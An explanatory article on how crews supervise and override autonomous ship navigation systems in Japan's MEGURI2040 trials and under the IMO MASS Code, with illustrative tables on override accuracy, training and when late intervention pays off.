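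One ship may use several of these arrangements between leaving its berth and docking. DFFAS+ is a Japanese consortium of 53 companies that develops autonomous navigation systems. Its overview, *DFFAS+ 概要説明*, describes five modes, based on whether a person's hands, eyes and mind are "on" or "off". "Hands on" means the person operates the rudder, engine and thrusters. "Eyes on" means they follow how the system collects and analyses information and makes plans. "Mind on" means they judge whether the result is safe.

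| Mode | Hands | Eyes | Mind | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous | Off | Off | Off | Takes no part in handling the ship |
| Monitoring, mind on | Off | Off | On | Thinks about the system's operation from time to time |
| Monitoring with approval | Off | On | On | Watches at intervals and approves actions |
| Track control | On or off | On | On | Keeps constant track of the ship and its surroundings |
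| Manual | On | On | On | Steers |

In full autonomous mode, nobody has to be watching, so the lack of an override doesn't show what a person thinks of a manoeuvre. In the next mode, the system still acts without approval, but somebody is supposed to notice if the result is wrong. Of the five modes, this one seems the most likely to produce missed overrides, because the person must judge the outcome without following how the system reached it and, according to the consortium, there is no margin before the system may drop to a lower mode.

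In monitoring with approval, a manoeuvre requires a person's consent, but the overview does not specify what the ship does if nobody responds. The last two modes are fallbacks. Under track control, the ship follows its route, so an officer who stops paying attention may miss a vessel in the way. Manual mode has no automated manoeuvres to override.

The consortium wants the bridge to be empty at times, with people elsewhere on board who can return the ship to normal operation in an emergency. It says the biggest difference from a self-driving car, whose system must handle an emergency by itself, is the time available. But the masters whom Wróbel and colleagues surveyed needed about three minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. The system would have to give at least that much warning before switching from full autonomous to manual mode. Everyone would also need to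 know which mode the ship was in and who had control, which the crew of the John S. McCain did not know.

In the presentation *MEGURI2040 開発概要*, the project's director, 桑原 (2024), sets out how the consortium planned to reduce the watch on a new container ship in seven steps during commercial service. An officer and a rating (a seafarer who is not an officer) would both be on watch with their minds on (paying attention) at the first step, and nobody would be on watch at the last. The fourth step is odd because the officer's mind would be off while the rating's stayed on, so the less qualified of the two would have to recognise that something was wrong.

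### Four certified ships

DFFAS+ is part of MEGURI2040, a programme launched in 2020 by The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity. By 25 March 2026, four of its ships had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels, according to the foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels*. The dates for the second and third ships below come from the foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026).

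| Ship | Type | Route | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger and car ferry | Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| Genbu | New container ship | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Cargo ship for wheeled vehicles | Hitachi to Kushiro | February 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

The foundation describes the ships as "Level 4", a term from self-driving cars for automation that needs no human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The crews still have work to do. When the ferry received its certificate, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) explained in *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025) that seafarers were always on board, handling radio calls and watching for other ships' lights and signal shapes. Kyodo News' *Passenger ferry in western Japan to run autonomously in world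 1st* (2025) calls the ferry's operation semi-autonomous. The 2024 plan also lists approving avoidance manoeuvres among the crew's tasks on all four ships, although it reserves some tasks for emergencies.

A certificate provides some evidence about the quality of a planner's manoeuvres. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association (JSTRA) describes an inspection in which experts assess the planner's simulated manoeuvres in basic and intermediate encounters, real sea areas and accident scenarios. They can also examine a manoeuvre in a simulator that reproduces the view from the bridge. The inspection does not test whether a crew can tell when to override the planner.

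### Thirty-five minutes on the Suzaku

In an earlier trial, from 26 February to 1 March 2022, the 95-metre container ship Suzaku made a round trip of about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay. The consortium's overview reports the results.

| | Outbound | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage time | 20 h 10 min | 19 h 38 min |
| Time the system was running | 19 h 39 min | 19 h 34 min |
| Share | 97.4% | 99.7% |
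| Avoidance manoeuvres | 107 | 34 |

The system ran for all but 35 minutes of the trip, or 98.5 per cent of the time. The consortium does not explain the remaining minutes. The crew may have taken over because of a dangerous plan, a sensor fault or a docking procedure, or as a precaution.

The 98.5 per cent figure may also overstate how much the software steered, because it may include time when a person ashore was in control. The consortium calls it the "unmanned navigation rate", but the shipping company NYK, which took part, says that the trial used remote operation and lists remote ship-handling from shore among the system's functions.

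Even if the software steered throughout, the figure would not show whether overrides were correct. Suppose that 3 of the 141 avoidance manoeuvres were unsafe, and that a crew took over three times for about 12 minutes each. The figure would be the same whether the crew overrode the three unsafe manoeuvres or overrode three safe ones and let the unsafe ones proceed.

| | Share under automation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
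|---|---|---|---|
| Crew that picks the unsafe manoeuvres | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Crew that picks safe ones | 98.5% | 0% | 98% |

A crew that paid no attention could achieve 100 per cent. The number of avoidance manoeuvres is more useful because it indicates how much work each mode would create. On the outbound trip there was one every 11 minutes. An officer who had to approve each one could easily start approving them out of habit.

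Neither the March announcement nor the August update from The Nippon Foundation (2026) gives the share of time the four certified ships spent under automation or the reasons for manual control. The ministry's draft plan for the trials, *MEGURIの４隻の実証運航で検証する事項*, includes equipment status, responses to alarms, the crew's work and the watchkeepers' observations. These records could show why people took over if someone asks the watchkeepers for their reasons. The ministry's notice *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026) scheduled an interim report on crew workload for 5 August, but a change in workload would not explain individual overrides.

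### The master's authority

The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, gives a human master responsibility for the ship in every mode. The master must have the means to intervene when necessary, and the company's procedures should preserve the master's overriding authority. The master may work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time.

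The Code defines an override as taking control of functions "under autonomous or remote operation". A master on board could therefore override a colleague ashore as well as the software. Override controls should be simple and take effect immediately. They should also be independent of the system they override, because a button that relies on the navigation software may fail along with it.

The Code requires the master's approval before the system uses or changes a voyage plan, but does not explicitly require it for avoidance manoeuvres. These must be timely, follow the COLREGs and not create another intolerable risk. If conditions require the ship to depart from its voyage plan, the system should alert the master. It is unclear whether a large turn to avoid another vessel counts as a change to the plan and so needs approval. Designers and national authorities therefore seem to have some freedom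 to choose between approval and veto.

Another provision is harder to reconcile with full autonomy. Under it, people responsible for the ship should always be "able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, with ample time and enough information to do so. A person who is not paying attention can meet this standard only if a warning comes early enough, and the system cannot warn of a danger it has failed to detect.

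The Code also calls for records that allow investigators to reconstruct automated decisions, and for companies to keep them for at least 30 days. These records would help researchers compare an override with the manoeuvre it replaced, although they would still need to know the officer's reason for overriding.

The Code is voluntary for now. It took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, so it does not apply to passenger ferries. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

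### Training people to decide

The MASS Code calls for extra training on a ship's autonomous systems and for drills on emergencies and system failures. Its training provisions do not specifically include practice in telling a sound manoeuvre from an unsafe one. Good evidence on how to teach navigators this skill is also lacking.

A European project plans an experiment on manual overrides in a realistic bridge simulator, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The participants, ship's officers and technically trained people from outside shipping, will first navigate by hand, then supervise an autonomous passage in which the system makes a deliberately faulty decision. Some of them will then receive training in trust calibration. The researchers hope to derive thresholds for manual overrides and a written procedure on when and how to intervene, modelled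 on a captain's standing orders for the night. The project's page lists no results yet.

The faulty decision should show who notices a bad manoeuvre and how quickly. But the published outline puts the training last, so to find out whether it works, the researchers would need to test everyone again afterwards, including those who had no training. They would also need to include some manoeuvres that look strange but are sound, because otherwise a participant who overrode everything would appear to have learned perfectly when to override.

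The next table shows why this matters. It compares officers before training with officers after each of two imaginary courses, using the earlier example of 10,000 encounters with 100 unsafe manoeuvres.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Needed overrides made | Needless overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 75% | 75 | 2,475 |
| After a course that makes officers more suspicious | 90% | 50% | 90 | 4,950 |
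| After a course that improves their judgement | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 |

Both courses add 15 needed overrides, but the first also adds 2,475 needless ones, or 165 for each unsafe manoeuvre it helps officers stop. A test with only faulty manoeuvres would not reveal this difference.

Accident records suggest that training is worth improving. The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026) reports that the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, reviewed 471 casualties between 2005 and 2025. Technology was the direct cause of 35, and safety management had failed in 89 per cent of those. Technology-related casualties more often involved people misusing, misunderstanding or ignoring a system than hardware breaking. The institute recommends realistic training and familiarisation with each ship. But a review of accidents can't show how much such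 training would help, because it leaves out ships that had none.

Tsipursky (2026), in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, proposes a simple exercise in which an instructor shows trainees a reassuring AI summary of the traffic, then adds a conflicting observation from another source. Trainees must explain the summary's claims, what evidence would confirm or contradict them, what is still unknown, and when to call a superior. Tsipursky offers no trial data. Asking trainees to explain the conflict is sensible, as long as the AI is right in some of the exercises. Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why an aid might err increased people's trust in it even when that trust was unwarranted, so a lecture on the system's weaknesses may not be enough.

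### When it is too late to step in

The case for relying on the crew's judgement is that they have information the planner lacks. They may have agreed on a manoeuvre by radio, seen a signal light, or learned that local ferries wait for cruise ships. They often have several minutes to use what they know, and the master is accountable for the result.

The case for limiting late intervention is that people often take over badly when time is short, as many did in the canal-ferry experiment. A late turn can also cancel out the other ship's manoeuvre.

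The threshold for stepping in can reflect both arguments. In this example, an accident again counts as a loss of 20, and a needless override ordinarily counts as a loss of 1. The chances in this table are invented.

| | Early takeover | Late takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing the accident if the plan is unsafe | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of causing an accident if the plan is safe | 1% | 30% |
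| Benefit B | 18 | 6 |
| Cost C | 1.2 | 7 |
| Intervene if the chance of an unsafe plan exceeds | 6% | 54% |

A vague doubt justifies an early override but not a late one. But an officer who sees a kayak dead ahead that the system has not detected may be 95 per cent sure the plan is unsafe, and should take over even at the last moment. Locking people out of the controls would prevent that override and conflict with the MASS Code's provision for immediate control.

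Designers could instead encourage officers to use their judgement early. The planning software could require approval while there is plenty of time, then switch to acting unless an officer vetoes the manoeuvre. A shipping company would have to set when the switch happens for each ship and crew, because people differ widely in how quickly they can respond. Officers could also ask for a wider passing distance or a lower speed without taking over completely.
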